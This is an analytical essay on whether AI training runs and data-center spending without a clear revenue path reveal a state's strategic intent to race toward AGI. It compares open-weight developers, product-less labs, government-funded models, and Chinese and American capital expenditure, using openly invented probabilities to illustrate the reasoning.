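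Whether a training run has a revenue path depends on what its owner expected at the start, because some runs meant to produce a product fail. In April 2025 Meta announced a very large model called Llama 4 Behemoth, but it later postponed the release, reportedly because its engineers could not improve the model enough. An outsider who sees an expensive run and no product can't easily tell whether the model fell short or is being kept secret.

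A training run has no revenue path only if its owner never had good reason to think that the model, the lessons from it or its effect on the rest of the business would repay the cost. Three kinds of run might seem to qualify: runs that produce models the developer gives away, runs by private laboratories that sell little or nothing, and runs that governments pay for.

### Models that anyone can download

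Open-weight models may still have a revenue path, though they look like the clearest case of training runs without one. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released the trained parameters of its Kimi K3 model on July 27, 2026, so that anyone could download and run it. But K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and analysts quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3 revenue* expect few customers to run a model that large on their own machines and most to pay someone else to run it.

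Moonshot was already selling access to its models before K3. *Kimi估值升至315亿美元 ARR突破3亿美元 API收入增长400%* (李, 2026) reports that the company's annualized revenue passed $300 million in mid-June. More than 70 percent came from developers who pay to connect their own software to its models.

Moonshot also wants a share of what others earn from K3. The model's licence requires any company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over 12 months to sign a commercial agreement with Moonshot, according to 腾讯科技's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*. In August Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 percent of their revenue from K3 services. If the three sold $1 billion of those services a year, Moonshot would receive up to $300 million, and the cloud companies would pay for the chips. The talks were at an early stage and might have failed, but they show that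 Moonshot has a revenue path in mind.

Moonshot's path to revenue may not be a good one. Dina (2026) points out in *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* that open weights are proving a hard way to make money. *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the company raised $3.5 billion in July. That is more than 11 years of revenue at the June rate, but Moonshot had hoped for only $1 billion to $2 billion. Private investors were eager to take part, and they were looking forward to a Hong Kong stock market listing.

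DeepSeek is a harder case. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, paid for everything at first, so no outside investor could insist on a return. In May 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spent almost four hours explaining the company to potential investors. A transcript leaked in July, and one of the investing institutions confirmed it to 李 and 温 (2026, *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*).

Liang told the investors that open weights don't reduce DeepSeek's revenue, because its prices are too low for anyone to undercut. DeepSeek charges enough to recover the cost of its servers in ten months, which Liang equates with a sixfold profit. These figures are consistent if a server lasts five years, because it would then earn back its price six times. Other companies can download the model, but they run it less efficiently and would lose money at DeepSeek's prices. If DeepSeek charged far more, they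 could offer the same model for less and take its customers.

Giving models away has other commercial uses. Liang said it gives employees a sense of achievement and helps keep the team together, which he considers the one thing he cannot compromise on. He also said DeepSeek's competitors had no reason to celebrate its price cuts.

According to Huxiu's version of the transcript, which the site could not check against a recording, Liang said that $1 billion in yearly revenue would cover all of DeepSeek's costs, including research. That was before DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) in October. If it spends half of that on chips that last five years, the chips alone will cost about $1.6 billion a year. DeepSeek now needs more revenue to cover its costs, but it still has a revenue path.

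### Laboratories without products

Some private laboratories have raised billions before selling anything. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else before then. It said this would protect its work from short-term commercial pressure. Within a year it had raised about $3 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. Thinking Machines Lab, also founded by a former OpenAI executive, raised $2 billion in July 2025 without a product, but launched one that October.

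Investors in such a company can make money even if it never has a customer, because a larger company may buy it for its researchers and methods. In 2025 Meta reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, and after that failed it hired the startup's chief executive. These investors are making the kind of long-shot bet that venture capital is meant for.

Companies with plenty of customers also keep models to themselves, sometimes for a while and sometimes for good. They have at least four private reasons:

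- **Safety.** In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use it to produce disinformation. It released the model nine months later. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI spent months testing it before the release in March 2023.
- **Copying.** A rival can train its own model on the answers of a better one, a technique known as distillation. American officials accuse Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model in this way to build K3, which Moonshot denies. A developer that worries about this loses less if its best model stays inside.
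- **Cost.** The strongest model may need too much compute to serve at a price customers would accept, particularly during a shortage.
- **Research.** A developer can use a model to build the next one. Liang said that DeepSeek designs its models first for its own use and only then for customers, as he thinks this is the fastest way to AGI. The list of his remarks on the Chinese news site Ifeng includes this one.

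Liang also promised not to release a weak model while keeping a stronger one inside, according to Ifeng. Outsiders have no way to check.

A government can also keep a model off the market, for example through limits on access like the Trump administration's. Such limits are evidence of the government's aims but not of the company's.

### Models trained with public money

Governments have paid for training runs that no customer was ever likely to repay. The better-documented ones are small, by their developers' own figures.

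| Model | Who paid | Size of the run | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α (2021) | Pengcheng Laboratory, a Chinese state laboratory, with Huawei | 2,048 Huawei chips | The developers published a smaller version |
| BLOOM (2022) | France, through a grant of supercomputer time worth about €3 million | 384 Nvidia A100 chips for three and a half months | Open weights |
| Falcon 180B (2023) | A research institute of the Abu Dhabi government | About 7 million chip-hours on up to 4,096 A100s | Open weights |
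| Apertus (2025) | Switzerland, through two federal universities and the national supercomputing center | About 6 million chip-hours on up to 4,096 newer Nvidia chips | Open weights and training data |

The Swiss run would have cost about $14 million at the March 2026 rental price of $2.35 an hour for an H100. Moonshot raised 250 times as much in one summer. A country might spend $14 million on a model to support its languages or its researchers, or out of national pride. Abu Dhabi trained Falcon on machines rented from Amazon, which would be a strange choice for a secret programme.

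Chinese ministries have also paid for AI research that had no customers. In early 2025, ChinaTalk described two such efforts. One was a national "megaproject" that spent $300 million, mostly on dozens of small research projects. In the other, the industry ministry listed AGI as a focus of a funding round, but the data centers it had in mind would hold 1,024 chips each. By comparison, DeepSeek had about 20,000 high-end chips or their equivalent in May 2026, if the leaked transcript is right.

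These cases are a biased sample, since outsiders know about them because someone chose to publish. A government with a secret military model would not put the weights online. The public record therefore shows that states do train models without a revenue path for harmless reasons, but it provides little evidence of how often they do so for other reasons.

### Belief in AGI as a private motive

The founders of several AI companies say they are building AGI and regard products as a step on the way. Moonshot's Yang Zhilin has called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". According to *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* (林, 2026), Liang told investors that DeepSeek's single main line of work is AGI and everything else is a by-product. He compared the business that others are fighting over now to sesame seeds and said the watermelons come later.

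Some people treat AGI as a commercial bet with a distant payoff. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has reasoned that wages make up half of the world's GDP, so a machine that could do most human work would create the largest industry in the world. Someone who sees a 1 percent chance of earning $1 trillion from AGI can justify spending up to $10 billion on it, even if the most likely outcome is a total loss. An analyst who thinks AGI is impossible would see no revenue path for the same spending.

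Liang's version is harder to explain by profit alone. He has no doubt that AGI will be worth a great deal, and DeepSeek is preparing to list its shares in Shanghai in 2027. But he also said that DeepSeek could double its prices and customers would use almost as many tokens. If he is right, DeepSeek is passing up nearly half the revenue it could earn. He calls this restraint a strategy that makes AGI more likely. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang also put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into DeepSeek's first outside funding round in June 2026.

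DeepSeek openly forgoes revenue and has an explanation that doesn't involve the state, which is a problem for anyone who treats forgone revenue as a sign of strategic intent. The explanation could be false, or partly a sales pitch, and low prices also win goodwill and hurt competitors. But the 20 billion yuan of founder Liang's own money is a costly index, in Jervis's sense, of his beliefs rather than Beijing's.

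An analyst therefore has to rule out belief in AGI as an innocent explanation, along with forecasting errors and races for market share. Belief in AGI is a common explanation, and it probably accounts for more very large training runs than any government does, because the companies whose founders profess it run most of the world's largest clusters.

### When a company's purpose becomes its government's

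Investment beyond commercial demand is evidence of a state's strategic intent only if the state is responsible for the excess. A founder who wants to build AGI may be useful to a government without acting for it. The company's purpose could become the state's if the state pays for the training run, directs it, or compels access to the result.

DeepSeek shows how hard even the first of these is to judge. Ifeng, citing The Information, reports that state investors supplied 2 percent of the money in its first outside round and 27 percent in its second. China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and two state-backed securities firms each invested 2 billion to 8 billion yuan. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* describes some of the investors as among the country's most powerful state-backed institutions.

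The jump is notable, but private companies and funds, led by Tencent and the battery maker CATL, supplied most of the other 73 percent, and they presumably expect a return. A state insurer that buys shares in a popular company shortly before the company lists may expect one too. State money would be much stronger evidence of a state purpose if private investors had refused to join.

The size of a funding round is also a poor guide to the size of the training runs it will pay for. While DeepSeek was raising the money, the price in China of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan, more than five times the price in most countries. Spent entirely on these servers, the round would buy about 44,000 chips in China, compared with more than 220,000 elsewhere.

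Who directs DeepSeek matters more than who funds it, and the evidence suggests that Liang does. In the first round, every outside investor except the national AI fund had to give up its votes and promise not to sell for five years unless DeepSeek listed earlier. Jiang notes earlier speculation that a state chip fund would lead that round, but Liang led it himself. The national AI fund invested 1 billion yuan in a company worth about 400 billion, so its votes can have little influence.

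An investor can have more influence than its share of the votes suggests. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main subsidiary in China and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats. An observer should look for similar rights, such as a veto over releases or a say in which models the company trains.

A government does not need to own shares in a company to compel access to its models. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support intelligence work, and America's Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put defence orders first. Such laws cover every company in the country, so they do not help distinguish one training run from another. They mean only that a government may be able to take over a finished model even if its developer did not train it for government use.

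### What outsiders can see of a training run

Outsiders can learn a good deal about the size of a training run by watching the data center go up, estimating its power supply and sometimes tracing its chips. Everlyn and colleagues identify the tenants of individual Chinese data centers this way, even though ByteDance, the biggest tenant, publishes no accounts. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs roughly 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide. An industry analyst cited by Global Times believes that DeepSeek has already trained a model with more than 2 trillion parameters.

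If the developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it learned from, anyone can estimate the computation with a standard rule:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters in use × tokens of training text

DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours, which implies that the chips ran at about a third of their rated speed. That is normal, so the two figures are consistent.

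DeepSeek priced those hours at $2 each, for a total of $5.6 million. Many readers took this as the cost of the model, but the company had stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, which can account for most of a developer's spending.

These methods work less well for a secret run, because its owner publishes neither figure. Even a perfect estimate of the computation would not show what the model is for, because that depends on contracts, instructions and plans that power use does not reveal.

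### Two identical unreleased models

Suppose two companies in the same country each spend $1 billion on training, use the same chips, finish on the same day and produce identical models. Neither releases its model. Before selling access, the first company wants to find out whether its model would help criminals break into computer networks. The second has agreed to reserve its model for the government.

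An observer who infers strategic intent from the missing revenue would draw that conclusion about both companies and be wrong about one. The two companies look the same from outside, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the observer should not change their prior belief.

The evidence improves a little with time. Suppose that after six months, a company like the first has a 60 percent chance of still using its model without selling it, and a company like the second has a 90 percent chance. The ratio of these chances is 1.5, which raises a 10 percent suspicion to about 14 percent. If the chances after three years are 2 percent and 40 percent, the ratio is 20, and the same 10 percent suspicion rises to 69 percent. These numbers are invented, but the delay they illustrate is a real problem, because the model is three years out of date by the time the evidence is good.

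Evidence from inside the companies would settle the question much sooner. The first company should have a list of tests, a standard the model must meet and a rough release date. The second should have a government contract and users with security clearances. But this evidence can overlap. A company that fears its model could break into networks has good reason to let government experts test it, and perhaps to let them fix the security holes the model finds before anyone else learns of them. Outsiders, and to some extent insiders, would then see a state with early access to a powerful model.

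An order from its government could also turn the first company into the second overnight, with no new chips or training. A rival worried about what the model can do should therefore worry about both companies almost equally, whatever it concludes about their intentions.

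## Low spending as evidence that a state is not racing

If spending beyond commercial demand suggests a strategic purpose, then modest spending might suggest that a state has none. Analysts have mostly applied this inference to China. They ask whether China is racing to AGI, meaning that its government has an active programme to get there before the United States and is not just hedging.

### The 2025 debate over China's AGI ambitions

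In early 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk published a debate between two invented characters, a Believer who thinks China is racing and a Skeptic who doubts it. The Believer cited a pledge by the state-owned Bank of China to provide 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) for AI over five years. The Skeptic replied that this was only $28 billion a year, compared with the $100 billion a year planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data center project. The bank's money would also be spread across robotics, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials, and Chinese state banks rarely take risks on unproven research.

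The Believer then brought up Alibaba's plan to spend more than 380 billion yuan ($52.4 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than it had invested in the previous ten. The Skeptic replied that this came to $17.5 billion a year, less than a quarter of what Amazon alone had spent in 2024.

They also disagreed about why nobody in China was building clusters of 100,000 chips. The Believer blamed American export controls. The Skeptic thought Chinese investors did not believe strongly enough in AGI, since China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but had scattered them across many small sites.

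ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy. Some of the evidence was not about spending. In 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, endorsed work on *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a term that can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI". The People's Daily later explained it as AI that can do several different tasks. Baidu also had to wait months for a licence to open its chatbot to the public, a delay that a government in a hurry would probably have avoided.

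Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and the independent researcher Kristy Loke reached a similar conclusion in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025). They write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is near, and that its top leaders have not made AGI a national priority. Beijing mainly wants companies to adopt AI so that the economy depends less on cheap exports. They saw no sign of major investment in a Manhattan-type project. In their view, American companies are racing each other and use the prospect of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

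The absence of a large state AI project is better evidence that a state is not racing than low total national spending is, because a crash programme would need a concentrated budget. A secret programme could still go undetected, though probably not if it needed a cluster of 100,000 chips.

Brookings suggests that China is competing in different races: to make models more efficient, to get people around the world to use them, and to build AI into cars, phones and robots. None of these needs the largest clusters. But Brookings says China has taken this approach partly because its companies have less money and cannot buy the best chips. Their spending therefore doesn't show what they would do with more money and better chips.

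### Spending under export controls

Low spending is evidence against a race only if a racing state would have spent more. A state that cannot buy advanced chips may spend little on them whatever its government wants. The table starts from a 30 percent probability that a state is racing, and all of its numbers are invented.

| Conditions | Chance of low spending if racing | Chance of low spending if not racing | Belief after low spending | Belief after high spending |
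|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips freely available, no boom | 10% | 80% | 5% | 66% |
| Export controls, no boom | 70% | 90% | 25% | 56% |
| Export controls during a boom | 70% | 75% | 29% | 34% |

When chips are freely available, a racing state rarely spends little, so low spending lowers an analyst's estimate of the probability that a state is racing from 30 percent to 5 percent. When export controls force most racing states to spend little, the same observation lowers the estimate only to 25 percent. An analyst who lets low spending lower the estimate must also let high spending raise it, by an amount that follows from the same assumptions.

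Controls can change a company's spending without changing its aims. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for sales of advanced chips to data centers in Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. Large data centers also began to need licences to offer substantial computing power to Chinese customers. Ganglani (2026) reports in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* that Tencent expects to take longer to train its next model as a result. TMTPost reports in *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调* that Alibaba may lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centers worldwide by 2032, and that its capital expenditure may fall somewhat. An observer who saw only the lower figures might think Alibaba had lost interest in AGI.

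How a country divides its scarce chips reveals more about its intent than how much it spends, because export controls do not dictate the division. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that meeting daily demand used the vast majority of the company's compute. According to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026), he contrasted this with the enormous resources that OpenAI and others were putting into next-generation research. A government determined to reach AGI first could have told Alibaba to prioritize such research over its customers, and Lin's account suggests that Beijing had not. Beijing's own limits on imported chips are further evidence that it is not racing.

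The Skeptic's argument about scattered chips also concerns how China uses the chips it has. Many of them are of different makes and would be hard to combine, which weakens the argument. But a government in a race could have stopped local officials from scattering the next million chips.

### Compute that company accounts leave out

Chinese companies also rent a lot of cloud compute. Rental usually counts as a running cost, so it does not appear in capital expenditure. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on remotely accessed Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips. American law allowed such deals at the time. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) cites an estimate from before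 the new rule that overseas data centers could supply about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027.

Smuggling hides more spending. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The true number could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

Analysts can estimate compute directly instead of relying on the accounts. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates by different writers. One added up the chips that China had obtained through every channel. The other worked backwards from what Chinese models need for training and for serving users, and arrived at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents. The writers did not share their numbers until they had finished, and their results were nearly identical, though ChinaTalk admits that both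 could be wrong in ways that cancel out. This is much more compute than Chinese capital expenditure alone would suggest, but it is still small for a country supposedly in a race. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* mentions an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry.

Rented chips are also better evidence of a company's ambitions than of a government's. The US government can cut off access to them, as it largely did in November. A government that planned to reach AGI first would be unwise to depend on chips that its rival could take away.

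### Doing more with fewer chips

A state that can build strong models cheaply might be making a serious effort even if it spends little. Chinese developers have become very good at saving compute. Brookings reports that DeepSeek's V3.2 came close to OpenAI's GPT-5 on complex reasoning, probably with far less compute. Alibaba stores the numbers in its models less precisely, which can halve the memory they need without hurting performance.

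But efficiency does not explain why a racing state would spend less. Suppose a new method halves the compute that a model needs. A company that only wants to match today's best model can buy half as many chips, but a company in a race would use all the chips it could get to train a more ambitious model.

Some of the savings may also come from distilling American models, which Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories of doing on a large scale. Distillation is a cheap way to follow a leading developer, but that developer has to build the better model first. It would suit a government that wanted to stay close behind the United States and keep the option of overtaking it later. Low spending is therefore weaker evidence against this kind of hedging than against an active programme.

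### Wuhan's other route to AGI

Watching chip purchases would be useless if a state pursued AGI by a method that needed few chips. In *Wuhan's AI Development*, a CSET study, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) argue that China's top state-funded institutes are trying to do this. In Wuhan, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and Huawei are introducing AI into local industry. An institute led by Peking University is building a "social simulator", a virtual society with millions of members. The researchers hope that AI will become more general by interacting with real or simulated surroundings instead of learning only from vast collections of text. They call this approach embodiment.

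Song-Chun Zhu, the Peking University institute's chief scientist, sums up the approach as "small data, big tasks". In an interview summarised in *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025), he argued that China should not follow America's focus on models that need huge amounts of data and compute. The main AI computing centre in Wuhan had a capacity of 0.4 exaflops in September 2024, a tiny fraction of the national total, so an analyst looking for unusually large clusters would ignore it.

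The Wuhan work is good evidence that state institutes want AGI, but weaker evidence of a race against the United States. Hannas and colleagues describe its aims as making production more efficient and supervising how people interact. Zhu has mentioned managing megacities and monitoring the movement of their populations. These aims concern domestic control, although a government that obtained AGI this way could also use it abroad.

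The project's low cost also limits what it reveals, since a government can fund a long shot in one city without being committed to it. China's best-known models, including those of DeepSeek and Moonshot, are still large language models trained on large numbers of chips. If the Wuhan approach began to outperform them, low spending on compute would no longer be reassuring.

### The jump in Chinese spending in 2026

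The figures in the 2025 debate soon became outdated. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent $20 billion on capital expenditure in the second quarter of 2026, according to Everlyn and colleagues, more than twice as much as a year earlier. For the first time on record, all three had negative free cash flow. The $20 billion excludes ByteDance, the largest spender.

The three spent about as much again in the third quarter.

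| Company | Capital expenditure, third quarter of 2026 | Change | Related revenue (yearly growth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 81.4 billion yuan | up 527% in a year | 63.6 billion yuan from financial technology and business services, including cloud (9.4%) |
| Alibaba | 50.5 billion yuan | up 60% in a year | 61.0 billion yuan from AI cloud and computing (53%) |
| Baidu | 7.3 billion yuan | down from 11.4 billion in the second quarter | 8.2 billion yuan from AI cloud infrastructure (94%) |

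Together these come to about $21 billion. The total is about $18 billion if Tencent's part includes only the cash it paid during the quarter, which the Chinese newspaper Securities Daily put at 65.1 billion yuan. Alibaba alone spent more than 118 billion yuan in the two quarters. At that rate, it would take about 19 months instead of three years to spend the 380 billion yuan that the Skeptic dismissed as too little.

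Most of the evidence suggests that China's AI spending rose in 2026 because its companies joined the same boom as everyone else, not because China started racing. Chinese businesses have moved from small trials of AI to using it in their main operations, and AI agents have added to demand. Chips and memory also cost more, so part of the increase in spending bought no extra capacity. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects the company to recover its investment in AI compute within three years, according to 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. He expects its cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028.

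Baidu's plans look even less like a race to AGI. DoNews' *百度：资本支出将严格聚焦于AI能力，AI云收入增速将保持在80%以上* reports that the company will limit new investment based on customer demand and how long it takes to recover its cash. It also reports that Baidu will not blindly chase foundation models, the large general models that developers use to build other products.

Tencent's spending is harder to explain, because its capital expenditure grew more than sixfold while revenue in the division that includes its cloud business grew by 9.4 percent. Tencent also uses AI in its own products, so that division's revenue does not include everything it might earn from the chips. It may also have bought chips early because it expected tighter controls. Securities Daily mentions uncertainty about supply rules as one reason for the sector's spending.

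With the table's invented numbers, high spending during a boom raises the belief in a race from 30 percent to only 34. But for anyone who thought in 2025 that low spending almost ruled out a race, the assumptions that justify such confidence imply that the 2026 jump in spending should have raised the belief in a race from the same 30 percent to 66. Analysts can avoid that conclusion by saying that export controls and the boom have made spending uninformative, but then they should not have relied on low spending either.

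In 2025, ChinaTalk named a better warning sign, which was the government or major investors radically centralising resources and changing their tone in public. Higher spending by three competing companies does not meet that test. Beijing's draft plan for a national network of AI data centers might partly meet it if the government adopts the plan and gives the network a single large purpose.

### American spending by the same yardstick

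If spending ahead of revenue indicates strategic intent, the United States looks much more strategic than China. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent about ten times as much as Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu.

An analyst in Beijing could also quote an American think tank on what the money is for. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) writes that companies and governments worldwide will put almost $1 trillion into data centers this year "with a single goal: building transformative AI."

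In its *2024 Report to Congress*, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under the proposal, Congress would fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the defence secretary would give AI supplies a DX rating, which puts defence orders ahead of all others. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. One of them, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover.

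The proposal would make American spending very hard to interpret. The government would buy AGI through contracts with companies already building data centers for customers, so outsiders could not easily separate the government's share of the spending from the rest. The recommendation is much better evidence of strategic intent than any spending figure, because it states a goal and specifies who should pay. But it is evidence of the commission's intent, and the commission cannot spend the money itself. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke thought in 2025 that the Trump administration was more skeptical about AGI than its predecessor. If Beijing mistook the commission's recommendation for government policy, it might start the programme that the commission feared.

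### How Chinese analysts read the American boom

Several Chinese commentators treat the American boom as a financial excess rather than a plan for domination. In *China’s AI Strategy*, Di expects America's "AI bubble" to burst. Shen (2026), an economist at Peking University, describes a "capital-fuelled frenzy" that is giving way to fiercer competition in *Three Warnings of the U.S.’s AI Predicament*. Caixin Global's *America Risks an AI Bubble While China Risks Falling Behind* (2026) warns of Chinese underinvestment as well as American overinvestment. These are published opinions by civilians, and Chinese military planners may disagree.

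Chinese analysts find strategic intent in American export controls instead. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance argues that three successive American administrations have all assumed that China is their most important strategic competitor in AI. Chan reports that the Chinese government called the November rule "economic coercion". Export controls are a sensible place to look for strategic intent, because a government with purely commercial aims would have little reason to restrict its own companies' sales.

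Some American analysts do interpret Chinese data centers as a sign of strategic intent. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) describes them as part of a "state-directed campaign to dominate" AI.

### Excusing one's own excess

People usually know the innocent reasons for their own country's excess investment better than they know a rival's. An American analyst can explain Amazon's spending by competition, optimism and the fear of missing out, while a Chinese analyst knows that county officials spend to have something to show their superiors. Each may fail to look for such explanations in the other country and conclude that its spending must be strategic.

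Comparing similar companies can show whether an analyst is judging them by different standards. Like Amazon, Alibaba had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, at minus 34.5 billion yuan (about $5 billion). It expects its cloud revenue to grow by 30 to 45 percent next year and by at least 50 percent by 2028, close to Amazon's forecast of more than 40 percent a year. An analyst who accepts Amazon's forecast as a commercial explanation needs a specific reason to reject Alibaba's. State direction could be one, but the analyst would have to show that it caused the spending and apply the same test to American companies with defence contracts.

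Analysts can also make a suspicion impossible to refute by counting both high and low spending as evidence for it. If China builds too many data centers, they say it wants to dominate, and if it builds few, they say export controls are holding it back or it is hiding its plans. In ChinaTalk's debate, the Believer dismisses a Chinese vice premier's statement that China will not engage in "unrestrained international competition" as an attempt not to alarm American policymakers. The Believer may be right, but if every level of spending fits the suspicion, spending is not evidence for it. Analysts could guard against this by writing down in advance what level of spending would change their minds.

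Some of the organisations that interpret Chinese spending also have a stake in American policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* lists SCSP and CSET among the groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about a race with China. SCSP co-wrote the report on China's "campaign to dominate", and CSET published the study of Wuhan. Their evidence may still be sound, but the two publications are not fully independent of each other.

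Judging intent by spending also reflects American priorities. American Affairs, a policy journal, argues that Americans grade the race by the size of data centers, scores on model tests and the time left until AGI, and rarely by the measures that matter to China. It warns that China became a peer competitor by selling good-enough products at very low prices. A state that wanted to gain influence by supplying the whole world with cheap models might spend little on giant clusters and still have a strategic purpose.
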